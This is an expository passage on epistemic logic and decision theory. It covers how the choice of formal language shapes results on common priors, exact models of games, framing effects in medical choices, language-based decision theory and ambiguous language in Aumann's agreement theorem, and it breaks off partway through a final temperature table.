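A theorist who uses formulas must choose a language, and the choice can make an idea easy or hard to state. Halpern illustrates this with Feinberg's 2000 work on common priors. Feinberg wanted to use formulas about the players' present beliefs to state when those beliefs could have come from one shared probability distribution.

In the set-based approach, with finitely many states and two players, a common prior exists exactly when there is no payment, varying from state to state, that player 1 always expects to be positive and player 2 always expects to be negative. If both players' beliefs come from one prior, their expectations have the same average under that prior, so player 1's cannot all be positive while player 2's are all negative. Conversely, if there is no common prior, the set of priors that would give player 1 her present beliefs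 and the set that would give player 2 his have no member in common. A plane then separates the two sets, and its coefficients, adjusted by a constant, give the payment.

The payment may need to take several values. In the following example, player 1's cells are {a, b} and {c, d}, and player 2's are {b, c} and {a, d}. The second and third columns give the probability each player assigns to a state when in the cell that contains it.

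| State | Player 1's probability | Player 2's probability | Payment to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 2/3 | −4 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 |
| c | 1/2 | 1/2 | −6 |
| d | 1/2 | 1/3 | 7 |

No common prior exists, because it would have to make a as likely as b, b as likely as c, and c as likely as d, but also make a twice as likely as d. Player 1 expects to receive 1/2 in either of her cells. Player 2 expects this payment to be −1/2 in the cell {b, c} and −1/3 in the cell {a, d}, so he expects to gain from taking the other side of the bet. A bet on a single event would not reveal the conflict, because no event has a probability above some fixed number in both of player 1's cells and below that number in both of player 2's.

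Feinberg's language can express that a player gives a formula a probability of at least α, but it cannot express weighted sums of probabilities, so it cannot express in general that a player's expected payment is positive. Take a payment of 1 if f is true, −1 if g is true, and 0 otherwise, where f and g are never true together. Its expected value is positive exactly when f is more likely than g. No formula in Feinberg's language can express this comparison, because each formula mentions only finitely many numbers α. Suppose f and g are equally likely, and none of the numbers in a given formula equals the probability of f, g, or any combination of them. Moving a small enough amount of probability from g to f then makes f more likely than g without changing whether the formula is true.

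Halpern reports that Feinberg had to work hard to get round this limit, and that the lack of a symbol for common knowledge caused further technical problems, which Feinberg solved elegantly. A language with weighted sums of probabilities would have made the characterisation straightforward. Leaving out these sums did not reduce the computational complexity of deciding which formulas are valid, according to results Halpern cites from his work with Ronald Fagin and Nimrod Megiddo.

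The language also affects how a theorist describes the players. Many economists describe a player's beliefs by her type, roughly a complete description of what she believes about the world and about the other players' types. In 1998, Heifetz and Samet constructed a space of all possible types using what they called expressions. Halpern regards these expressions as formulas of a language of belief, though the construction presents them as events.

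A theorist can turn a model with states into one with types by assigning each player, at each state, the list of statements about her beliefs that are true there. The number of types depends on which statements the language contains. Suppose all four states in the diners' model are equally likely. If the language contains both p and q, diner 2 has two types, one certain that diner 1 is messy and one certain that diner 1 is clean. If it contains only p, then at every state diner 2 gives p a probability of one half and has the same beliefs about diner 1's beliefs, so she has a single type. Diner 1 has two types in both cases.

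This could change a prediction, because if a strategy assigns one action to each type, diner 2's single type must act the same way whether or not she sees sauce on diner 1's face. In the original model, her strategy could be to hand over a napkin only when diner 1 needs one. The theorist can avoid the error by including q, but only if she notices that diner 2 may act on it. Halpern says that whether two models are the same depends on the language, a point he credits the logician Adam Bjorndahl with stressing. A theorem that treats models with the same structure as identical therefore depends on the language too.

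### Descriptions that no single model fits

Real descriptions of games often don't specify what the players know about each other. Artemov (2022), in *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic*, argues that theorists are wrong to replace such a description with a single natural-looking model. He credits Aumann with identifying the gap between games described in words and the models theorists use to analyse them.

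In Artemov's simplest example, a coin has landed heads, and Alice knows this but Bob does not. Students usually draw two states, heads and tails, that Alice can tell apart and Bob cannot. In this model, Bob knows that Alice knows how the coin landed, and Alice knows that Bob does not know. The description implies neither, because Alice might have looked in secret, or she might suspect that Bob looked too.

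He calls a model exact if the formulas true at its actual state are just those that follow from the description. An exact model exists only if the description is consistent and settles every formula of the language, because each formula is either true or false at any state of a model. Conversely, a consistent description that settles every formula has an exact model, because its consequences form a complete list, which is one of the states of the canonical model.

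Few ordinary descriptions are this thorough. "Both players know m" leaves open whether player 2 knows that player 1 knows it, while "It is common knowledge that m" settles every formula that mentions only m and the players' knowledge. The puzzle of the messy diners is also thorough enough if it specifies which faces are messy and makes it common knowledge that each diner knows whether the other's face is messy but not whether her own is. Artemov's theorem then shows that the four-state model is exact. Without the common knowledge, that model would be one of many that fit the description, since diner 2 might, for example, have seen her reflection in a spoon.

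Artemov's example is a short centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. The argument below works with payoffs such as these.

| Where the game ends | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stops at the first move | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at the second move | 1 | 4 |
| Alice stops at the third move | 4 | 3 |
| Alice continues at the third move | 3 | 6 |

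Both players are rational and cautious, so each continues only if they know that continuing will leave them at least as well off as stopping. The description leaves out whether either player knows that the other is rational.

At the third move, Alice would stop, because 4 is more than 3. Bob therefore cannot know that she would continue, since nobody can know a falsehood. For all he knows, continuing at the second move would leave him with 3 instead of 4, so he would stop. Alice likewise cannot know that Bob would continue. For all she knows, continuing at the first move would leave her with 1 instead of 2, so she stops there.

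In some models of the game, Bob knows that Alice would stop at the third move, and in others he is unsure, but the cautious players stop in all of them. The description therefore determines what happens even though no single model is exact. This result depends on knowledge being true. If Bob could be certain of something false, he might expect Alice to continue and then continue himself.

An exact model can also be impractically large. For a version of the messy-face puzzle with n children, the model has 2ⁿ states, while the length of the description grows with n². With twenty children, the model has more than a million states, while the description has about four hundred assumptions. In poker, four players with five cards each can receive more than 10²⁴ combinations of hands. Players reason from the rules and the cards they see, without writing down the state space. For a related reason,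 Artemov objects to the usual assumption that all the players know the model they are in. They are especially unlikely to know the canonical model, which has uncountably many states.

The criticism applies most strongly to theorists who choose one model without checking which of its features the description supports. Artemov thinks they often reach correct answers anyway because they don't rely on features missing from the description, much as a geometer doesn't rely on the peculiarities of the triangle she has drawn. Theorists who use sets also don't have to choose a single model. Bonanno's set-based theorem covers every model of a game, and a theorist could likewise prove that Alice stops in every partition model of the centipede example where the players are rational and cautious. Formulas make it easier to see which assumptions such a proof uses.

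## Choices that depend on how a condition is worded, 1982 to 2026

People sometimes choose differently when the same facts are described differently. In a well-known study, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some groups read how many of every 100 patients lived, and others read how many died.

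| Treatment | Survival wording | Mortality wording |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 live through treatment, 68 are alive after one year, 34 after five years | 10 die during treatment, 32 within one year, 66 within five years |
| Radiation | 100 live through treatment, 77 are alive after one year, 22 after five years | 0 die during treatment, 23 within one year, 78 within five years |

Subtracting the numbers in either column from 100 gives the other column. Yet 18% of people chose radiation after reading the survival figures, and 44% after reading the mortality figures. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 26 in every 100 people would choose surgery under the survival wording and radiation under the mortality wording. Surgery was more attractive under the survival wording in all three populations, including the physicians.

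The standard theory of choice cannot represent this difference. In the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 version, an act is a function from states to outcomes. A person who satisfies Savage's axioms ranks acts as if she multiplied the utility of each outcome by the probability of its state and added the results. Consider the act "have surgery if 90 of 100 surgical patients live, and otherwise wait". Replacing "90 of 100 surgical patients live" with "10 of 100 surgical patients die" changes the sentence but not the function, because the two phrases are true in the same states. She must therefore rank the act the same under either wording.

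### Programs as objects of choice

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, replaced acts with strings of symbols, which they call programs. They start with a finite stock of basic tests, which are yes-or-no statements about the world, and form further tests with "not" and "and". They also start with some primitive choices, such as "perform surgery". If t is a test and a and b are programs, then so is

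if t then a else b

Programs can contain other programs, as in "if t₁ then a else (if t₂ then b else c)".

As before, an interpretation assigns each test an event. It also assigns each primitive choice a function from states to outcomes, so each program becomes an act in Savage's sense. The program "if t then a else b" has the same outcome as a in the states where t is true and as b in the others. Savage's theory takes the states and outcomes as given, but Blume and colleagues start with only the programs and a person's preferences among them, and construct the states and outcomes from those preferences.

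A person also has a theory, which here means a set of tests she takes for granted. Every test in it must be true in every state. For example, someone who follows baseball takes for granted that a team has a weak defence exactly when it has bad pitching or poor fielding. Someone who doesn't may treat "weak defence" as a separate matter, and so may rank two plans for improving the team differently even though a fan would see them as the same plan.

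In the medical case, let Lᵢ(k) be the test "k of 100 patients are alive after i years" and Dᵢ(k) the test "k of 100 patients have died within i years", where i = 0 stands for the period of treatment. Let S mean that the 100 patients have surgery and R that they have radiation. The survival wording becomes the test

t₁ = (S ⇒ L₀(90) ∧ L₁(68) ∧ L₅(34)) ∧ (R ⇒ L₀(100) ∧ L₁(77) ∧ L₅(22))

and the mortality wording becomes

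t₂ = (S ⇒ D₀(10) ∧ D₁(32) ∧ D₅(66)) ∧ (R ⇒ D₀(0) ∧ D₁(23) ∧ D₅(78))

A person who reads the survival figures compares "if t₁ then surgery else a" with "if t₁ then radiation else a", where a can be any program. The two options differ only if t₁ is true, so her ranking of them is her preference given t₁. For the mortality figures, t₂ replaces t₁. Her theory does not yet link Lᵢ(k) to Dᵢ(100 − k), so she can prefer surgery given t₁ and radiation given t₂. To describe a person who sees the connection, the modeller adds "Lᵢ(k) exactly when Dᵢ(100 − k)" to that person's theory for every i and k.

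### Cancellation and the representation theorem

The main axiom, cancellation, restricts how she may rank programs. An atom specifies whether each basic test is true or false, so n basic tests give 2ⁿ atoms. Given an atom, every program reduces to one primitive choice. The axiom applies to two equally long lists of programs that, in every atom consistent with her theory, reduce to the same primitive choices, each appearing the same number of times. If each program in the first list except the last is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, the axiom requires the last program in the second list to be at least as good as the last in the first.

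Here is an example with one basic test, "it is raining", and two primitive choices.

| List | Program | If raining | If dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Umbrella | umbrella | umbrella |
| First | Hat | hat | hat |
| Second | If raining then umbrella else hat | umbrella | hat |
| Second | If raining then hat else umbrella | hat | umbrella |

Consider two lists of choices. The first contains "umbrella" and "hat", and the second contains "if raining then umbrella else hat" and "if raining then hat else umbrella". Whether or not it rains, each list yields one umbrella and one hat. Suppose a decision maker finds "umbrella" at least as good as "if raining then umbrella else hat". These differ only in dry weather, so she evidently likes the umbrella at least as much as the hat when it is dry. By cancellation, she must also find "if raining then hat else umbrella" at least as good as "hat", another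 pair that differs only in dry weather.

Cancellation implies that her preferences are transitive, and that her preference between a and b given a test does not depend on what she would do if the test were false. It also rules out some rankings that have both properties. For example, if a coat is added to the choices and (x, y) means "x if raining, y if dry", she might prefer (umbrella, hat) to (hat, umbrella), (hat, coat) to (coat, hat), and (coat, umbrella) to (umbrella, coat). If she were adding up values, the first preference would mean that the umbrella's value in the rain exceeds its value in dry weather by more than the hat's does. By the same reasoning, the second would put the hat ahead of the coat, and the third would put the coat ahead of the umbrella, so no numbers can satisfy all three.

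Blume and colleagues prove that a person who can compare all the programs satisfies cancellation exactly when her ranking matches the programs' expected utilities under some finite set of states, set of outcomes, interpretation, probability distribution and utility function. The interpretation has to respect her theory, and the atoms consistent with the theory can serve as the states. If she cannot compare some programs, a stronger form of cancellation yields a set of probability distributions and utility functions, and she ranks a above b only when all of them agree.

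The theorem alone does not determine her beliefs. The proof first assigns a number v(s, a) to each atom s and primitive choice a, such that she ranks programs by the sum of these numbers over the atoms. It then defines outcomes finely enough to write the sum as expected utility. For instance, if "surgery in s" and "surgery in s′" count as different outcomes, the modeller can choose any positive probabilities and set the utility of "a in s" to v(s, a) divided by the probability of s. Blume and colleagues therefore accept that it makes sense to speak of beliefs and desires only if something outside the theorem justifies the choice of outcomes. Money prizes can provide this justification. If there are lotteries, a best and a worst prize, and an axiom that she values prizes alike in all states, her probability for t can be found by comparing two options. One is "if t then the best prize else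 the worst", and the other is a lottery that gives the best prize with chance r and the worst otherwise. The probability of t is the r at which she is indifferent between them.

We can now see how the theorem accommodates a person who changes her mind in the cancer experiment. Three kinds of state are enough.

| State | t₁ (survival figures) | t₂ (mortality figures) | v(surgery) − v(radiation) |
|---|---|---|---|
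| x | true | false | 1 |
| y | false | true | −1 |
| z | true | true | 0 |

Given t₁, only states x and z matter, and surgery scores 1 higher than radiation. Given t₂, only y and z matter, and radiation scores 1 higher than surgery. The decision maker ranks programs by a sum over states, so she satisfies cancellation. If her theory links living to dying, it excludes x and y. Both comparisons then depend only on z, so she must choose the same treatment under both wordings.

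### Missing arithmetic and missing logic

In state x, the survival figures are true and the mortality figures are false. This is impossible only because of what "live" and "die" mean and how subtraction works. State x breaks no rule for "not" or "and", because L₀(90) and D₀(10) are separate basic tests. Blume and colleagues call an interpretation standard if it follows those rules, so state x is compatible with a standard interpretation.

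Under a standard interpretation, wording cannot affect choice when two conditions are equivalent by the meanings of "not" and "and" alone. In the earlier example of two diners, p says that diner 2 has sauce on her face and q says that diner 1 does. The program "if p then offer a napkin else do nothing" reduces to the same primitive choice in every atom if p is replaced with (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ ¬q). Cancellation, applied to two lists of one program each, has no earlier comparisons to check, so each program must be at least as good as the other. Diner 1 must therefore be indifferent between them, whatever her theory contains. Programs with standard interpretations can represent the cancer experiment, but not a diner who fails to recognize a logical equivalence of this kind.

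Blume and colleagues represent her by allowing nonstandard interpretations, which can assign any event to any test, so that some states are impossible worlds. The modeller fixes a finite list of the tests that may appear in programs, and each way of marking those tests true or false takes the place of an atom. If the list contains p and the long formula, one marking makes p true and the long formula false. Diner 1 can then prefer to offer the napkin when the condition is written as p and to do nothing when it is written as the long formula. The representation theorems still hold, with almost the same proofs. Blume and colleagues give the example of two payments, one that depends on (t₁ ∧ t₂) ∨ t₃ and one that depends on ¬((¬t₁ ∧ ¬t₃) ∨ (¬t₂ ∧ ¬t₃)), where the t's are now arbitrary tests. Few people would notice that these conditions are equivalent.

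The physicians in the cancer experiment probably weren't missing anything, since they surely knew that 10 patients die if 90 of 100 live. A defender of the model can say that a person's theory contains the equivalences she uses when she chooses, which may be fewer than those she would accept if asked. This is plausible for someone who reads one column and never converts it into the other, but it would not explain why someone with both columns in front of her would still choose differently depending on which one the doctor read aloud.

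### Impossible worlds derived from preferences

States in which logic fails had already served as a model of what people know. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, derived them from choices. In his example, a person can take $100 or a box. A blackboard says that the box contains nothing if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, the box pays $200 in every consistent state, so standard theory predicts that she takes it. A real person doesn't know the digit and may well take the $100.

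A theorist could add inconsistent states to Savage's model at the start, but Lipman found this unsatisfactory. If an agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits, the model needs at least 100,000 states in place of one, and the agent has to rank every way of assigning money to them. The agent would also need sensible preferences after learning, for example, that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a. Savage suspected in 1967 that a theory without logical omniscience would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

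Lipman therefore keeps the ordinary states and acts and represents the wording in the information a person receives. She has a separate ranking of the acts for each consistent set of statements she might learn. If she ranks acts by expected utility over the ordinary states, two logically equivalent sets of statements must lead to the same ranking, because they rule out the same states. When they lead to different rankings, Lipman concludes that she does not recognise the equivalence. He then adds an impossible world in which one set is true and the other is not. For instance, if diner 1 acts differently after learning p than after learning the long formula, Lipman adds to her state space a world where only one of them is true.

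This works only if her mistakes follow a pattern. Say that information I conveys I′ to her if I logically implies I′ and adding I′ to I does not change her ranking. Lipman proves that a suitable set of worlds exists exactly when two conditions hold:

- If I conveys I′ and I′ conveys I″, then I conveys I″.
- I conveys a set of statements exactly when it conveys each statement in the set.

If each ranking has a utility function and one further mild assumption holds, she acts as if she maximised expected utility over the enlarged state space.

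Both conditions exclude people a modeller might want to describe. Someone with time for only one step of reasoning may get from I to I′, and on another occasion from I′ to I″, but never from I to I″. Someone else may see that each of two facts follows from I but still learn something when she hears them together. Lipman acknowledges both limits. He also places no restriction on an act's payoffs in an impossible world, which leaves the modeller considerable freedom to fit the data.

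### Descriptions as partitions

Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, captured some effects of wording without formulas. They keep a state space and treat a description as a partition of it, whose cells are the events the description mentions. One insurance contract might list a $500 deductible for surgery. Another might list a $500 deductible for a laminotomy, a kind of back surgery, and $500 for any other surgery. The contracts provide the same cover, but a buyer may pay more for the second because it reminds her of a reason she might need surgery.

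In their model, each event E has a weight ν(E). Given a partition π, the buyer assigns E the probability

ν(E) ÷ (sum of the weights of all the cells of π)

Suppose "surgery" has weight 2, "laminotomy" 1, "other surgery" 2 and "no surgery" 8. Surgery then has a probability of 2/10, or 20%, under the short list and 3/11, or about 27%, under the long list. If every event's weight equalled the sum of its parts' weights, the description would make no difference and the model would reduce to ordinary expected utility.

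The formula extends support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994. They held that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a person comparing hypotheses A and B gives A the probability s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)), where s measures how strongly the evidence seems to support each. In one of their studies, people rated the strength of basketball teams from 1 to 100 and estimated each team's chance of winning particular home games. With the ratings as s, this ratio predicted the estimates closely, with an R² of 0.97 in the aggregate.

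In an older example, the mathematician Jean d'Alembert argued that two tosses of a fair coin give at least one head with probability 2/3. He counted three cases as equally likely: heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads. Ahn and Ergin represent his reasoning by giving every event the same weight. If someone had offered him a bet on "heads, then tails", he would have had to split the first case in two, and equal weights would have given the correct answer, 3/4.

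Overlooked possibilities cannot explain all the evidence that Ahn and Ergin review. When experimenters divided salary ranges more finely, MBA students at Duke University changed their estimates of Harvard Law graduates' salaries a great deal but their estimates for their own programme's graduates much less, which suggests that unfamiliarity matters. However, people also judged the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the week differently depending on whether they thought of the other six days separately or as a group. Everyone knows the days of the week, so in this case the wording probably works by drawing attention to some possibilities.

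The survey *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) discusses Lipman's information sets, Ahn and Ergin's partitions and the programs of Blume and colleagues as ways to capture different cases of framing. Partitions cannot represent the cancer experiment, because "alive after one year" and "dead within one year" divide the possibilities into the same two cells. But they can separate p from the long formula, which mentions two ways for p to be true and so splits one cell into two. Programs with standard interpretations can represent the cancer experiment but cannot separate p from the long formula.

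| Model | Can "90 live" and "10 die" lead to different choices? | Can p and the long formula? | Can p and ¬¬p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's acts | No | No | No |
| Programs, standard interpretations | Yes | No | No |
| Programs, nonstandard interpretations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lipman's information sets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ahn and Ergin's partitions | No | Yes | No |

### Actions described by their results

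Blume and colleagues use formulas for the conditions in a program but leave the primitive choices unanalysed. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) use formulas to describe the choices too. Their primitive actions have the form do(φ), which means "make φ true". A policy-maker might compare do(minimum wage is $15) with do(true), which amounts to doing nothing. The first description is incomplete because it doesn't specify whether businesses will close or jobs will disappear.

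For each state and each formula φ, a selection function picks one state where φ is true, which we can think of as the closest such state, much as in the logic of conditionals described earlier. States also serve as outcomes here, since an action moves the world from one state to another.

Bjorndahl and Halpern recover the selection function from preferences. Suppose the policy-maker is indifferent between do(wage is $15) and do(wage is $15 and jobs disappear), but not between the latter and do(wage is $15 and jobs remain). She then acts as if raising the wage would cost jobs. Besides cancellation, the theorem needs three axioms:

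- If ψ implies φ, then "if ψ then do(φ)" is exactly as good as doing nothing, because φ is already true whenever she acts.
- Suppose φ is equivalent to "φ₁ or φ₂ or … or φₙ". Given any complete description of the starting point, do(φ) is exactly as good as do(φᵢ) for some i, and so is do(ψ) for any ψ that follows from φᵢ and implies φ.
- The closeness that her preferences reveal is transitive.

If a person can compare all the actions and satisfies these axioms, then there are states, probabilities, utilities and a selection function for which the person ranks the actions by expected utility. The constructed states describe how things were before the action as well as how they are now, because an action's value may depend on the starting situation.

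The second axiom is demanding. A policy-maker who thinks that a higher wage has an even chance of eliminating jobs would naturally rank do(wage is $15) strictly between the version in which jobs disappear and the one in which they remain. The axiom forbids this once the starting point is fully described. To represent her uncertainty, the modeller has to add a basic statement, such as "employers can easily automate", that settles what would happen. The axiom also makes logically equivalent results equally good, as a list containing only φ₁ shows. Bjorndahl and Halpern say that people might react differently to "every citizen is paid at least $15 an hour" and "every business owner must pay at least $15 an hour". Their framework allows this, as they say, but only if the two sentences contain different basic statements.

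In *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023) add plans with several steps, such as walking to a café and then phoning a friend if it is open. The initial atom no longer determines what such a plan does, because a later test depends on the results of earlier steps. They therefore build states from trees that record, for every sequence of steps, which result would be closest at each point. Their representation theorem covers plans of any length. They state that cancellation, in the form they use, prevents a person from distinguishing logically equivalent formulas. They concede that the axiom is "not particularly intuitive" and hope to replace it with weaker principles that are easier to judge.

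### Exploitation and confusion

A critic may object that people who choose in these ways make mistakes that others can exploit. The insurance example shows how, if the weights stay the same and the buyer cares only about expected money. Contract f pays $100 for any surgery. Contract g pays $99 for a laminotomy and $98 for other surgery. When the buyer compares two options, she considers only the events needed to describe both.

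| Comparison | Events she considers | Values | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| f or $25 in cash | surgery, no surgery | f: $20.00 | $25 |
| $25 in cash or g | laminotomy, other surgery, no surgery | g: $26.82 | g |
| g or f | laminotomy, other surgery, no surgery | g: $26.82, f: $27.27 | f |

A dealer could charge her a small fee each time to exchange f for cash, cash for g, and g for f, leaving her with the contract she started with, minus three fees. The alternative is to value each contract using only the events needed to describe it. She then values f at $20 and g at $26.82, even though f pays more than g for every kind of surgery. Kopylov (2015), in *Framing in Expected Utility and Ambiguity Models*, states the general dilemma. Beliefs that depend on the description of each option separately conflict with the principle that a better payment in every state makes a better option, and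 beliefs that depend on both options together conflict with transitivity. Ahn and Ergin accept intransitivity, and prove that if all descriptions are available and a person's preferences contain no cycles, her beliefs cannot depend on the description.

But the dealer may not be able to repeat the trick. Ahn and Ergin point out that if wording affects people by reminding them of possibilities, nobody can make them forget. After the buyer has read about laminotomies, she values f at $27.27 and refuses to sell it for $25. In that case descriptions only become finer, and Ahn and Ergin need no axiom about cycles. The dealer can keep collecting fees only if wording affects the buyer by directing her attention, and her attention shifts back when the original wording is restored.

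In the model of Blume and colleagues, cancellation guarantees transitivity, so no such cycle can occur, but the person is still vulnerable in another way. If her choices in the cancer example depend on state x, where "90 live" is true and "10 die" is false, and she values money the same in all states, she must give x a positive probability. She would then pay something for a bet that wins only in x, and the seller could never lose. Like anyone who bets against a better-informed opponent, she is at a disadvantage, but she stops losing once she learns that the two descriptions are equivalent. People may also protect themselves by avoiding what they can't understand. Lipman suggests that a contract that in fact guarantees a steady income may look risky to someone who can't work out its terms, and that she may prefer a simpler contract that covers less.

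Another form of the objection is that a theory of rational choice does not apply to people who are merely confused. Blume and colleagues take no position on whether people should treat equivalent descriptions alike. They reply that framing is compatible with maximising expected utility over the person's own states, and that their theory can still be tested. A reversal between two wordings does not refute it when the wordings are separate basic tests. But suppose a patient prefers surgery to radiation if the survival figures hold, when the plan is otherwise to wait, and prefers radiation to surgery if the same figures hold, when the plan is otherwise to take a drug. These preferences violate cancellation. An experimenter can check for this violation without assuming that the patient and the experimenter divide the world into the same states, an assumption that tests of Savage's theory usually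 need.

The representation still fits both of a patient's choices equally well, so it does not tell a doctor which one to follow. Tversky and Koehler considered the principle of treating equivalent descriptions alike "normatively unassailable but practically unachievable", because nobody can think of every relevant possibility. In the cancer experiment, however, the missing description can be found by subtraction. McNeil and colleagues suggested that physicians and patients who know about these effects could make less biased decisions. A doctor can help by showing a patient both columns before she chooses.

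## One statement read in two ways, 2012 to 2022

In the cancer experiment, people responded differently to two wordings of the same facts. Two people can also respond differently to the same wording, because each takes it to mean a different event. For example, a diner may count one speck as sauce while another does not. This kind of ambiguity limits how far Aumann's agreement theorem applies to what people tell each other.

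### The step that needs a single event

By Aumann's theorem, two players with a common prior assign an event A the same probability if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. The shared value is the prior probability of A given M, the set of states reachable from the true state.

Suppose the four states in the diners' example are equally likely, and let A be "exactly one of us is messy", or {w2, w3}. Each of diner 1's cells, {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}, contains one state of A, so she gives A probability 1/2 whatever she sees. The same is true of diner 2, whose cells are {w1, w3} and {w2, w4}. These probabilities are the same in every state, so both are common knowledge. Every state is reachable, so M is the whole space, and the prior probability of A is 2/4.

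The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives the general proof line by line, adding up the cells in the same way. Player 1 assigns A probability q₁, and player 2 assigns it q₂. Summing over player 1's cells gives Pr(A ∩ M) = q₁ × Pr(M), and summing over player 2's gives Pr(A ∩ M) = q₂ × Pr(M). The left-hand sides are equal, so q₁ = q₂.

People can reach common knowledge of their probabilities by telling them to each other. Aumann gave the example of two people who at first think every bias of a coin is equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and the other tails, so they give heads on the next toss probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each works out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Suppose instead that each makes four tosses, and one gets three heads and the other gets one. Their probabilities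 are again 2/3 and 1/3, but neither knows how many tosses the other made, and the 1/3 could come from a single toss. Each may therefore give more weight to her own tosses, and their revised numbers may still differ. By the theorem, they will go on exchanging and revising their numbers until they are equal.

The two people exchange the probabilities they give to the sentence "the next toss will come up heads", which people are unlikely to misread. Other sentences are easier to read in different ways. Suppose the cook's apron has between 1 and 10 spots, each number is equally likely, and neither diner has seen it. Let p be "the apron is dirty". Diner 1 calls an apron dirty if it has at least 4 spots, diner 2 only if it has at least 6, and each knows the other's standard. Diner 1 then gives p probability 7/10, diner 2 gives it 5/10, and both numbers are common knowledge.

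Diner 1 attaches the event P₁ to the sentence p, and diner 2 attaches P₂. Summing over cells still gives Pr(P₁ ∩ M) = q₁ × Pr(M) and Pr(P₂ ∩ M) = q₂ × Pr(M). Only the last step fails, because the left-hand sides are now different numbers. The theorem itself is still true, since both diners give P₁ probability 7/10 and P₂ probability 5/10. They disagree about p even though they agree about every event.

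### Two readings of "she believes it"

Halpern and Kets (2012), in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*, started from a puzzle about the stock market. Trade seems to require common knowledge that buyer and seller disagree about what a share is worth, yet people trade constantly. Economists usually explain this by dropping the assumption that traders have a common prior. Halpern and Kets kept that assumption and instead allowed traders to interpret the same statement differently.

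Their model has a state space and, for each player i, a partition, probabilities and an interpretation πᵢ. Its language includes weighted sums of probabilities and a symbol for common belief, both of which Feinberg's language for common priors lacked. The formula Bᵢφ, "player i believes φ", means that she gives φ probability 1. A formula is true or false at a state only according to some player. The interpretation πᵢ determines which basic statements are true at each state according to player i, and "not" and "and" work as usual. [φ]ᵢ denotes the set of states where φ is true according to player i.

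Formulas about another player's beliefs need a further decision. If diner 1 wonders whether diner 2 believes that the apron is dirty, "dirty" could have diner 1's meaning or diner 2's. Halpern and Kets define both possibilities:

- **Outermost scope:** according to i, player j believes φ if j gives probability 1 to [φ]ᵢ.
- **Innermost scope:** according to i, player j believes φ if j gives probability 1 to [φ]ⱼ.

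Outermost scope suits a player who applies her own meaning of the words to everyone because she has never noticed that others may use them differently. If she knows about the ambiguity and judges each person's beliefs by that person's meaning, innermost scope suits her.

Their simplest example has one state, in which p is true according to player 1 and false according to player 2. The state could be an apron with exactly five spots that both diners can see. With only one state, the players have the same prior and the same information.

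Under outermost scope, player 1's event for p contains the only state, and both players give that state probability 1. According to player 1, both players believe p, both believe that both believe it, and so on, so p is common belief. By the same reasoning, it is common belief according to player 2 that p is false. Under innermost scope, player 1 believes p and player 2 believes not-p, according to both players. Because this holds at the only state, it is common belief that they disagree, so they have agreed to disagree.

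Unaware players never do this. If player 1 assumes that everyone shares her interpretation, she reasons as if in an ordinary structure with one interpretation, where Aumann's theorem holds. She and player 2 differ about what is common belief without noticing it. Halpern and Kets think this situation is rather common.

Some cases lie between the two. A politician may choose a phrase because different groups of voters will understand it differently, while each group thinks its own reading is the only one. Innermost scope can represent these unaware voters too if, for each group, the modeller adds states in which everybody reads the phrase as that group does and makes those the only states the group considers possible.

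### How far the probabilities can differ

A little ambiguity allows only a little agreed disagreement. Halpern and Kets call a formula ε-ambiguous if the states where the players' readings differ have a total prior probability of at most ε. The formula must contain no symbols for belief or probability. They prove that, if every state is reachable, it cannot be common belief that player i gives φ a probability below b and player j gives it a probability above b′, when b′ is greater than b + ε. (The printed proposition gives both probabilities to player i, but the proof makes clear that the second is player j's.)

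The proof uses Aumann's sums twice. If it is common belief that player i's probability is below b, then the prior probability of [φ]ᵢ is below b. Likewise, the prior probability of [φ]ⱼ is above b′. But the two events differ only on states with total probability at most ε, so their probabilities differ by at most ε.

The apron example reaches this limit exactly. The diners' readings differ when the apron has 4 or 5 spots, which has probability 2/10, and their probabilities for "dirty" are 7/10 and 5/10, a difference of 2/10.

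The condition that every state is reachable matters. Suppose the cook tells both diners that the apron has either 4 or 5 spots, so only those two states are reachable. Diner 1 is then certain that the apron is dirty and diner 2 is certain that it is not, even though their readings differ only on states with a prior probability of 2/10. In general, the gap can be as large as ε divided by the prior probability of the reachable set, so rare ambiguities can cause complete disagreement when only borderline cases are reachable.

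### Hearing the same words

John Harsanyi argued in the 1960s that differences in people's probabilities should come only from differences in their information. Aumann wrote in 1987 that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for differing. Economists use this argument to justify the common prior. Halpern and Kets (2014), in *Ambiguous Language and Common Priors*, examine the argument by treating information as arriving in words. Each player receives a signal in each state, and her cell consists of the states where, by her own reading, she receives that signal.

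Two players who receive the same signal can still disagree, even when nobody misreads anything. Player 1 might receive a signal only in state a, while player 2 receives it in both a and b. In state a both receive it, but only player 1 knows the state. Without ambiguity, the players agree if each also believes that both received the signal. Their cells are then the same, apart from states with probability 0, so both have updated the common prior on the same set. It is then also common belief that both received the signal.

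This last argument fails under ambiguity. Halpern and Kets show this with an example that has four equally likely states. We can illustrate their example with a setting from Crescenzi's *Coordination through ambiguous language* (2022), where Ann and Bob disagree about when the air temperature is extreme. Suppose Ann calls it extreme below 0° or above 30°, and Bob below 5° or above 35°. Each steps outside and notices only whether the temperature is extreme by their own standard.

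| Temperature | Extreme for Ann | Extreme for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | yes | yes |
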